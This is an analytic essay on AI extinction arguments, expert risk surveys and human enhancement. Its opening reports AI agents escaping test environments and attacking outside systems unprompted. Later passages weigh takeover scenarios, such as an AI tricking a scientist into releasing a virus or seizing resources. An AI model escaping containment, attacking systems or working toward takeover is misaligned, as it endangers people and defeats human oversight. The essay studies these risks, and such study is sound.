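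Present training does not reliably control even what AI agents do. They have broken out of test environments and attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. An optimist can answer that the methods work well enough so far, since today's assistants usually do what people ask and refuse many dangerous requests, and Hubinger himself says that the risk from current models is low. But good behaviour is consistent with many different goals. An employee who wants to rob the firm may still arrive on time for years. Hubinger, whose job is to work out how to align superintelligence, says researchers have no plan yet for doing so. This evidence makes the premise the best supported of the four, although developers could still find better methods or delay superintelligence until they do.

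Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution that an AI's goals will differ from ours. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave people a taste for sweet food and sex rather than an overriding desire to have descendants. Once people had the technology, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Training may likewise give an AI preferences that lead to good scores during training but to something quite different when it has more options.

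The analogy with evolution has a weakness. Our ancestors had no way to learn what evolution was selecting for, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value and why. A model that predicts such writing well has to represent kindness and fairness in some form, and developers can then reward it for acting on them. This could produce values much closer to ours than a process like evolution would.

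Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people is different from being like them. A swindler can understand his victims' hopes without sharing them. This shows that training on human data doesn't guarantee human values, but the data may still affect a system's values. The size of the effect probably depends on the rest of the training. The more a system learns by trial and error on difficult tasks, and the less by imitating people, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values.

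### Would it cost too much to keep us?

Nearly any large project goes better with more energy and materials, whether the aim is to prove theorems or to fill the galaxy with statues. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with such a project would most likely consume the Earth for resources and kill us as a side effect, without needing to hate us, much as a builder kills ants on a building site. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources can be useful for many goals but deny that every capable AI must seek power. A system that wanted only to answer the question in front of it and then stop would have little use for a planet's worth of resources, but companies want AI that can carry out long and ambitious projects.

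Even an ambitious AI might leave us alone, because space contains far more resources than the Earth does. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave us that light and still capture almost all of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky has answered that an AI would need a reason to give up even a small share of its resources. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and billionaires do not send $77 to everyone who wants it. The AI would also start out on Earth, so its first power stations and factories would compete with us for land, and their waste heat could make the planet too hot for people. Humans left to themselves might also build a second superintelligence, which the first would have good reason to prevent.

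This answer is convincing if the AI is wholly indifferent to us, but much less so if it cares a little. Many billionaires do give money to strangers, and an AI that cared faintly about humans might well give up a two-billionth of its sunlight for them. The premise about resources therefore depends on a strong form of the premise about goals, in which training on human data leaves the AI with nothing that favours our survival. Yudkowsky and Soares call survival scenarios niche and add that most would be catastrophic anyway. An AI with a faint interest in humans might keep us in the enclosure, or breed us into creatures that are easier to look after, much as people who liked wolves ended up with pugs. That is possible, but it would contradict the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

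People might also bargain for their lives by offering to work. Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so a superintelligence could in principle gain by hiring us. But the wage might be too low to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, and their number fell steeply. Suppose the land needed to feed one worker could instead power machines that do a hundred times her work. The AI would gain more by taking the land, and only a law it could not break or a force it could not defeat would prevent that.

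Bargaining is more promising before the AI has won. If the AI thought it had a 60% chance of winning a war, it might prefer a guaranteed half of the solar system to fighting, and so might people. Each side would then need some way to hold the other to the deal as the AI grew stronger.

### Could people stop it?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against a chess program far stronger than any human. A player can be sure she will lose, but she can't predict which moves will beat her, because then she would be as good as the program. This is why they need not describe exactly how a superintelligence would win. But the comparison assumes that both sides start equal. An ordinary player who begins with enough extra pieces can beat any program, and humans would begin the real conflict with all the factories, armies and laboratories. People disagree about how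 much intelligence can make up for such a handicap.

Critics have focused on the physical steps. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that assembling a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. The temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right, and a single mistake can ruin it. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system could trick one of them into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI might not even need to trick a human if it had an automated laboratory.

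Larsen's reply addresses access to a laboratory but not Xing's main point, which is that most first attempts in biology fail. A failed attempt could warn people. But the AI does not have to kill everyone with its first weapon. Living spread across the world protects people well against a single plague, but poorly against an AI that has gained lasting control and has robots to maintain its power supply. Such an AI could take a century to kill scattered survivors, or keep building until nothing could live on Earth.

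Yann LeCun argues that every technological threat has led to countermeasures, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which examines arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. An AI that tried to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. He also argues that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too fast for any one system to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects control to fail, compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single dangerous error, then keep it free of such errors for a hundred years or more while it modified itself.

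The history LeCun cites is a good guide to threats like spam, which come in many small instalments, because people can learn from the ones that get through, but it is a poor guide if one failure is enough to destroy humanity. The AIs he relies on for defence would also be trained by the same methods as the attacking AIs, so the doubts about setting an AI's goals apply to both. Yampolskiy sets the standard too high by requiring a guarantee of perfect safety, because people can survive errors that are small enough to correct.

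Koçak and colleagues used language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Across the 209 conclusions about existential risk in the interviews, the opposing sides also differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect, and seldom over values. Evidence could in principle settle such disagreements. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that the extinction forecast cannot be proved or disproved. She is right about the conclusion, since nobody can safely test it, but the individual premises are more open to evidence. For example, researchers can study whether training fixes a model's goals without building anything that could take over.

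The argument for losing control has fewer premises than the argument for extinction. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises for extinction an 80% chance, independent of the others. The chance that all four are true is then about 41%. The argument for losing control leaves out the premise about resources, which raises the chance to about 51%. The ten-point difference is the chance that people survive under an AI they cannot overrule. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is very likely. To reach 95%, they would need to be nearly 99% sure of each premise, and the objections about cost and human data make that much confidence hard to justify.

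### What experts estimate

Most AI researchers are far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but few are sure that we are safe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023. It included 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad.

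| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Advances in AI cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effects are extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

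AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or severe disempowerment, and that the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted replied. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

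The median answer doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean was only about two points higher than for the most general question of 2023. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. The answers are also nearly two years old, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

Several researchers have given personal estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Hubinger, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving,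 who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, and people who think the danger is negligible rarely give interviews about it.

### Why the numbers change with the wording

Two medians in the table of survey answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups were random and fairly large, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

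Other changes of wording have had larger effects. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, respondents put it 17 years away. When the question instead named several years and asked for the probability of reaching that point by each, the 50% chance was 34 years away. In a 2023 experiment they cite, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

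Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% really mean a tiny chance, such as one in a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so should be more likely to have compared it with other rare events, give similar or slightly higher numbers. She also rejects the suspicion that the survey mainly attracted worried people, because the invitation did not mention risk and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

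She is more concerned about what the respondents had in mind. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction, and written comments suggest that it may be a small part. A news report that calls the result a 5% risk of extinction therefore goes beyond what the researchers said.

Time limits and definitions get lost in the same way. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, which ends in 2036, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his estimate for "this decade". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts estimated that five kinds of AI risk, including weapons and unemployment, each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes in the next five years, even if people take practical precautions.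 That figure is similar to Hubinger's but measures something different. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, "catastrophic" there meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

Agreement on 10% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people hear one another's estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 AI models answered AI Impacts' question with a figure of about 10%. The models had learned from human writing, which includes reports of human estimates, so their answers can hardly count as 241 independent estimates.

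These percentages are judgements rather than measured frequencies. Anyone can check forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by collecting a thousand of them and counting how many of those days were wet, but there is no similar record of civilisations that developed superintelligence. Even the outcome here will be little help in judging who was right. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If it does survive, and one person had put the chance of destruction at 1% and another at 50%, that result was only about twice as likely on the first view as on the second.

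The surveyed researchers also forecast technological progress, and those forecasts can be checked. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. About three years later, according to Klainerman, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the solution is correct, it is a reason to distrust the researchers' dates. It does not show whether their estimates of the danger are too low or too high, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research but may also provide better tools for it.

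The estimates are best read as reports of how confident informed people are. They refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, but a government cannot use them to determine whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A reader of Hanania's post warned that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict the technology in time, in which case those estimates are not an argument against the restrictions.

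## Human enhancement: what it means and whether it can keep pace

Predictions of destruction mostly assume that humans stay as they are while AI improves. Some people who worry about this gap hope to close it through human enhancement. A treatment that only restores a lost ability does not count as enhancement, so a brain implant that lets a paralysed man type is medicine. The same implant and surgery would count as enhancement if they let a healthy man type five times as fast as anyone can with fingers.

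Forecasters give enhancement three different roles, depending on whether it comes before, alongside or after advanced AI:

- It could cause the break, if altered humans became superintelligent before machines did.
- It could let people keep up, if humans and AI improved together.
- It could be a benefit of AI, if a friendly superintelligence worked out how to do it.

Vinge thought human enhancement could cause the break in human history. He called this route intelligence amplification and thought it very likely to be much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. It includes the use of ordinary tools, and in 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had also hoped this route would be safer, but he gave up that hope. One of his early readers warned that it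 would create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman treats enhancement as a way for humans to keep up with AI. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. He calls this probably our best-case scenario. But he uses "merging" very broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Friendship with a chatbot would not remove the conflict he describes, because people can depend on an adviser whose aims differ from theirs.

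Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that people already rely on computers but can only type and speak to them slowly. He thinks a much faster connection would let humans keep up with AI.

According to Fortune (2026), the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that he expects tiny robots in the bloodstream by the late 2030s. On these dates, unenhanced people would have to live safely with advanced AI for about sixteen years before they could merge with it, so they would need another way to control it until then.

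Kurzweil gets his dates by extending trends in computing, communications and biotechnology, where performance typically doubles every couple of years. Bostrom objects that these fields are unusually fast, and that economic growth is a better measure of overall progress because it weights each technology by its economic importance. Between 2007, when Bostrom was writing, and 2045, something that doubles every two years grows about 500,000-fold, while something that doubles every twenty years grows less than fourfold. Kurzweil's merger needs surgery, medicine and manufacturing as well as chips, so his date for it is much less secure than his date for human-level AI.

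### Brain implants in 2026

When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement, still fire, and an implant can record their signals. *The Merge*, a magazine article by Vance with the same title as Altman's post, describes Neuralink's first operation, on Noland Arbaugh in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. A wireless device the size of a coin passes the signals to a computer, where software has learned which firing patterns go with which intended movements. The signals go only one way, so Arbaugh has to look at a screen to see the result.

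Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). By 25 November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin its first pivotal trial, according to Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Companies use pivotal trials to seek permission to sell a device, and this one is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant.

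Researchers measure these links in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so someone who picks the right square out of 1,024 every second transmits 10 bits per second. An able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh reached 9.51 in July 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 and said this was better than most able-bodied people can do. Nobody has independently checked that comparison, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026).

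The best rate therefore tripled in nine years, doubling about every five and a half years. After Neuralink's second implant, Musk predicted that the company would soon exceed the record "by orders of magnitude". The record has risen by 19% since July 2024. The test may partly explain this small rise, because there is a limit to how fast anyone can usefully move a cursor.

Speech gives a similar result, though. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech, and software turns his attempts to speak into words. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced nearly two million words, and averaged 56 words a minute. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because much of it is predictable, so his rate is about five bits per second. The system has transformed his life, but ordinary conversation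 is two or three times as fast.

Paradromics (2026), another implant company, recorded a much higher rate in two sheep, more than 200 bits per second. Its test measured how much a computer could learn from the sheep's brain activity about sounds they were hearing. This shows how much electrodes can pick up, but not how much a sheep or a person can deliberately send. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate human output at only about 10 bits per second, however people produce it. Paradromics replies that recording a person's movements ten times a second gives about 465 bits per second, and that a pianist reads, listens, interprets and works the pedals at the same time. The company sells fast implants, so it has an interest in the higher number. Both figures could be right, because most of a pianist's finger movements come from practice and she consciously decides only a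 few things each second.

A wider connection would also need more contact with the brain, and Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that every thread displaces tissue. Neuralink's patent, issued on 17 November, describes a way round this, in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the brain and grow into it. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, also wants to combine biology with devices to reach a much higher bandwidth, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that the company's first funding round was worth $252 million. Neither the patent nor the funding shows that either company's approach works in people.

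Vinge expected this difficulty. He thought a link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but that adding a new fast channel would be far harder because the brain has no structure ready to use it. He suggested putting the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, and trying this first in animals. If he was right, even electronic enhancement might not be possible until a new generation had grown up with the electrodes.

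### Choosing and editing embryos

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A computer then adds up the tiny effects of many thousands of genetic variants that large studies have linked to intelligence, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The clinic doesn't alter any genes, so the child has a combination that the parents could have passed on anyway.

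The expected gain is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos usually exceeds the average, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores among the couple's embryos. Carl Shulman and Bostrom's estimates in a 2014 paper correspond to a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which assumes a future score that captures nearly all the relevant common variants. The last column below shows the gains if the score captures only a fifth of that variance, which is probably closer to what clinics can do now.

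| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo's lead, in standard deviations | Gain with a nearly complete score | Gain with a much weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24 points | 11 points |

Few couples get more than about ten usable embryos from one round of treatment, so most could expect a gain of a few IQ points. That could matter to a child but would leave them well within the normal human range.

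Several rounds of selection could achieve much more. If laboratories could turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed the best embryos with one another and repeat the process without waiting for anyone to be born. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds, choosing the best of ten embryos each time, would add at most about 65 IQ points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs and sperm made this way, but doing it safely with human cells is much harder.

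Gene editing could in principle achieve the same thing by changing an embryo's DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls in whom he had tried to alter one gene to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Raising intelligence this way would be far harder, because no single variant has much effect. Scientists would have to make hundreds of edits without damaging anything else, and they would need to know that each variant affects intelligence and isn't just correlated with it.

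Both methods have the same delay. An embryo chosen today will need about twenty-five years to become a trained scientist, however good the laboratory is.

### Uploading

Uploading means moving a human mind onto a computer. Bostrom describes three steps:

1. Scan a brain in fine detail, for instance by preserving it in a glass-like state, slicing it and photographing the slices under microscopes.
2. Use software to trace the neurons through the images, rebuild the network and add a model of how each type of neuron behaves.
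3. Run the whole network on a powerful computer, connected to a robot body or a virtual world.

The better the scan and the faster the computer, the less researchers would need to understand about a brain to upload it. They would have to know which details matter if they had only a blurred scan and a slow computer, but with a very sharp scan and enormous computing power they could copy nearly everything and understand little of it. Uploading therefore doesn't have to wait until neuroscientists can explain thought.

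Researchers are still a long way from mapping a human brain. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, the largest brain fully mapped by then. The number of neurons mapped had doubled about every four years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which would take another nineteen doublings, so at the same pace researchers would finish mapping one early in the next century. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, however, and AI is already speeding up the tracing of neurons, which used to be most of the work.

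Simulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Decades after the worm's wiring became known, researchers still lacked a simulation that did everything a living worm does, because a wiring diagram leaves out how strong the connections are and how chemicals change them. Researchers have had more success with the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a simplified model of its whole brain and correctly predicted many of the responses involved in feeding and grooming. Larger simulations exist, such as a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons that a team ran on a Japanese supercomputer in 2025, but they built it from data on many animals rather than copying a particular mouse.

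If uploading ever works, it could cause a break without any other AI. An upload could copy itself in minutes or hours, and each copy would have all the original's skills. Better software could then make the copies think thousands or millions of times faster than a biological brain. Bostrom considers an intelligence explosion realistic even if it comes only from more and faster human minds. Uploading is therefore the one kind of enhancement that might improve as quickly as AI does. But if it takes AI to make uploading possible, uploading will arrive too late to help anyone keep up with the first advanced AI.

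### Can enhanced humans keep up?

A human generation takes 20 to 30 years, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came thirteen months after GPT-5. If that interval held, AI developers would go through about twenty-three generations of models while one selected embryo grew to the age of 25. AI progress may slow long before then, but it would have to slow enormously for embryo selection to keep pace. Enhanced people would also be good at AI research, so they might speed up the AI progress they were meant to match.

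Implants do not have this delay, since a manufacturer can release a better one every year. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that a faster link to a computer does not make the brain think faster. The optic nerve can already carry about a million bits per second, according to Vinge, and our eyes take in far more than we have time to understand. Bostrom concludes that thinking faster would require upgrading nearly the whole brain, and that a device able to do that would itself be an advanced AI.

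Suppose a mathematician thinks for an hour and then spends six minutes typing out her idea. A perfect link between her brain and the computer would save her the six minutes, making her 10% faster. For a paralysed mathematician who needs five hours to write down the same idea, the same link would make her six times faster. Implants can therefore be very useful as medicine and still do little to help healthy people keep up with AI.

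A defender of implants can reply that the link would connect people to AI systems that think for them. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports a small example from October 2026. Engineers built a tool for a man who cannot speak. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, which an AI agent carries out on his computer. Neuralink presents this as a first example of what a faster link would allow. But the agent does the work, and it would do it just as fast for someone who typed the request.

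Chess shows how such a partnership can develop. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments should admit teams of humans and computers, and organisers later did. For some years, a good player with a program could beat the same program playing alone. Then the programs improved until the human had almost nothing to add. Firms would have the same reason to drop the human from a team if the human slowed the computer down.

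People might still want the link for supervision. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will probably need some fusion with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. A supervisor can give important orders in a few words, so she needs little bandwidth to send them, but she has to understand what she is approving. If an AI team produces ten thousand pages a day, she can read perhaps a few hundred. An implant that delivered the rest to her brain would help only if her brain could absorb them.

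### Waiting for better humans

If humans cannot speed up enough, governments could slow AI down instead. Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence, has proposed using the time to make some people much more intelligent, who could then work out how to align it. In his plan, enhancement comes before superintelligence, which reverses Kurzweil's order.

If 10,000 children each gained 12 IQ points from embryo selection, about 130 of them would score above 145, compared with about 13 without it. But more than ten million people already score that high, so this would barely increase their number. To be useful, enhancement would have to produce people more capable than anyone alive now, which would take several rounds of selection, extensive gene editing, or some way to enhance adults that nobody has yet demonstrated. If clinics began in 2030, the first children would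 turn 25 in about 2056.

Governments would therefore have to stop AI development for decades. Vinge thought this was impossible, because automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else develops it first. According to Bostrom, giving up a technology requires that enough people want to, that every country takes part, and that nobody reverses the decision for tens of thousands of years. A delay needs only the first two, since it can end once the enhanced scientists succeed. A halt would also be easier to enforce than Vinge assumed, because very few factories make advanced chips, but it would still need an agreement between rivals who distrust one another.

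Greater intelligence also might not make people more careful. Today's AI developers are already unusually intelligent, yet many still work on systems they consider dangerous. Yudkowsky hopes that sufficiently enhanced people would recognise when a safety plan would not work. That could plausibly prevent technical mistakes, but it is much less likely to overcome commercial and military pressure, because a scientist who sees that a plan is bad may not be the one who decides whether to go ahead with it.

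### Would they still be us?

Even if enhanced humans kept pace with AI, they might no longer be us. In the paper that sets out his three premises, Chalmers considers a man called Dave whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that work exactly the same way. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. He has kept talking, working and remembering his childhood, and no single operation seems enough to have ended his life. Chalmers concludes that Dave probably survives.

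The argument has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. Perhaps Dave fades in the same way, without dying in any particular month. But a heap shrinks as it loses grains, while Dave's circuits do everything his neurons did, so someone who thinks he survives can ask what he has lost. Anyone who agrees with Searle will answer that he has lost his consciousness.

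Copying leads to a different conclusion. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming him, and the copy wakes up in a computer. Both remember the same childhood and claim to be Dave, but if the original stubs his toe, the copy doesn't feel it. Most people would say that the original is Dave and the copy is somebody new. If the scan destroys his brain, it seems strange that the copy should become Dave just because the original is gone. Parfit argued that what matters in such cases is whether somebody continues our memories, plans and character, not whether that person is identical to us. On his view, more than one person can continue them.

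Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, treats uploading as a bet on whether Searle is right. If Searle is wrong, someone who uploads gains a longer and faster life. If Searle is right, that person dies and leaves behind a machine that only behaves like them. A healthy person who expects many more good years could lose a great deal by uploading. Someone with a month to live has much less to lose, so Agar's argument gives the dying little reason to refuse.

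Copies would also create practical problems. A man who made a thousand copies of himself before an election could outvote a village, and if one copy committed a murder, a court would have to decide whether the others were also guilty.

Vinge thought that a long life would raise the problem even without copying. A mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape, while one that did grow might become so large that it felt little kinship with the person it had been. Growing up is a small version of this change. Few adults share many of the concerns they had at four, yet hardly anyone thinks of growing up as a kind of death. The change Vinge described is much larger, but it is hard to say how large a change would have to be to count as a loss.

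The same question arises for the species. Bostrom writes that humanity could go extinct either by dying out and leaving nothing behind, or by changing into one or more new forms of life so different that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies this idea to Altman and argues that even the future he calls good would mean the disappearance of humanity. In his 2017 post, Altman did write that humans might either serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He has since described his aims more modestly. According to The Nation (2026), he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

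Truthdig is right about the biology if everyone merges completely. But extinction by transformation need not kill anyone. Each generation might choose a small change for its children and love them as parents do now, until a biologist ten generations later classified the result as a new species. Those who think extinction is bad because people die, or because nobody is left to carry on what they valued, have little reason to object to that. People who value the human species in itself do have a reason, and so does anyone who suspects that the changes would be less voluntary than this story makes them sound. (Artificial successors with no human past would be a different case, because no person would have become one of them.)

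Some people would refuse to change, so *Homo sapiens* would survive as a minority. Vinge hoped enhanced people would treat them kindly, perhaps by letting them feel like the masters of godlike servants.

### Objections to radical enhancement

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama's main concern is whether that kindness would last. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that altering human nature could undermine liberal democracy, which rests on the belief that people are equal in dignity because of something they all share. If some people become far more intelligent and live much longer than the rest, they may claim more rights, and the others may find it hard to argue against that claim.

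People already differ in intelligence, yet democracies do not give clever citizens extra votes, which suggests that equal rights do not depend on equal ability. But today's differences are fairly small, and the cleverest people still need everyone else to grow food, staff hospitals and fight wars. Enhanced people with their own AI systems might not need them. Fukuyama's argument against enhancement is therefore weak if everyone can have it, but much stronger if only a few can buy it.

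Agar's objection would apply even if everyone received the same treatment. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts moderate enhancement, up to about the best that humans have achieved naturally, but rejects going far beyond it. He thinks much of what we value is valuable for beings like us. Running a marathon is meaningful because it is hard for humans. Someone who could run one in ten minutes would have lost the reason for doing it, and might lose friendships and interests in a similar way.

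Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a test for objections of this kind in 2006. They suspected that many people oppose enhancement only because they prefer things to stay as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Their reversal test is to ask anyone who thinks raising some human ability would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both would be bad is claiming that the present level is close to the best possible, and needs to explain why. Human intelligence evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be quite a coincidence if the same level were also the best for living well today.

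They added a second version for people who worry that change itself is harmful. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and is about to lower everyone's intelligence. Doctors prevent the harm with a treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than before unless the doctors undo the treatment. Hardly anyone would want them to undo it. Someone who would keep the gain in that case needs a reason other than the harm of change to refuse the same gain in our actual situation.

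The test works well against a vague feeling that human nature is fine as it is, but it only requires an explanation, and both critics have one. Fukuyama worries about the gap between people, so he can accept that a higher average would be good and still object to how people would reach it. Agar can say that our relationships and projects developed around human abilities, which gives us a reason to stay near the present level whatever evolution was selecting for. Agar's explanation is better for large changes than for small ones, because few people would lose their friends by gaining five IQ points or lose their interest in marathons by running 5% faster.

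Small changes add up, which is a difficulty for Agar. If parents in each generation give their children a moderate advantage over themselves, every step may meet his standard, because the parents judge it against their own abilities, which have become normal. After enough generations, their descendants would be as different from us as the radically enhanced people he wants to prevent. To stop that, he would have to set the limit at today's human range and persuade people who had never lived within it to respect it.

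## Third outcomes, and whether three are enough

Someone who shares Agar's dislike of radical enhancement, and would also prefer not to be killed by an AI, has to hope for a third outcome. Writers have described at least four:

- People stay as they are and remain in charge of powerful tools.
- People survive as dependants of an AI that runs the world.
- AI takes humanity's place, and people accept it as their heir.
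- Governments agree to stop before anyone builds superintelligence.

A person could easily want one of these outcomes and dread another. Someone who hopes AI will remain a tool would probably call it a disaster if AI inherited the Earth.

### People in charge of powerful tools

Garreau's Prevail is the best-known future in which ordinary people keep control. Some years after his book, he explained it in Communications of the ACM through the story of an imaginary law student. Many of her classmates have bought enhancements. They have photographic memories, go without sleep for a week and send one another silent messages. They call her a "Natural", and they call people who cannot afford to keep up "The Rest". In the Heaven scenario, hardly anyone would want to stay as she is. In the Hell scenario, madmen or fools would use the same technologies to wipe out the human race within twenty years.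 Garreau complains that she can do little about either future, because both assume that steadily improving technology determines history.

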